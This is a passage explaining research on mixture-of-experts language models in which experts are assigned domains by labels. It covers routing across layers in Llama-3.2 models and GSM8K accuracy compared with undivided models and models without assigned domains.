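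The labels specified this division before the model could develop its own. Researchers could also have chosen the labels differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues assigned physics problems to the logic expert and everyday physical questions to the world expert, whereas Han and colleagues treated physical reasoning as a separate domain. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach specialization, but not that this division would arise without the labels, and it does not directly test pretraining.

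The third stage of training used no labels, yet the routing for each domain in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model stayed nearly the same throughout. Ordinary training can therefore preserve a division among experts that it might not have created. Early layers used mainly the language expert, while later layers increasingly used the expert for the relevant domain, a pattern that the labels did not specify.

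The researchers compared their models with undivided ones and with models that had the same four-way architecture but no assigned domains. All three kinds were trained on the same total amount of data. The table lists percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

| Starting model | Undivided | Four experts, no assigned domains | Four experts, assigned domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.8 | 30.5 | 34.7 |
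| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 51.6 | 57.2 |

Assigning domains to the experts recovered most of the accuracy lost by dividing the model, although the benefit was smaller or absent on some other tests. These comparisons measure only performance, so they don't show how much the experts without assigned domains specialized.

Teaching the experts an intended division of labor didn't always work. When AlKhamissi and colleagues copied only the feed-forward part of each block, as most mixtures of experts do, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model developed the division, but the 3-billion-parameter one and a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family did not. The experts in each layer of these models share attention, so giving each expert its own attention may have helped keep the domains apart, though it also gave each expert more parameters.
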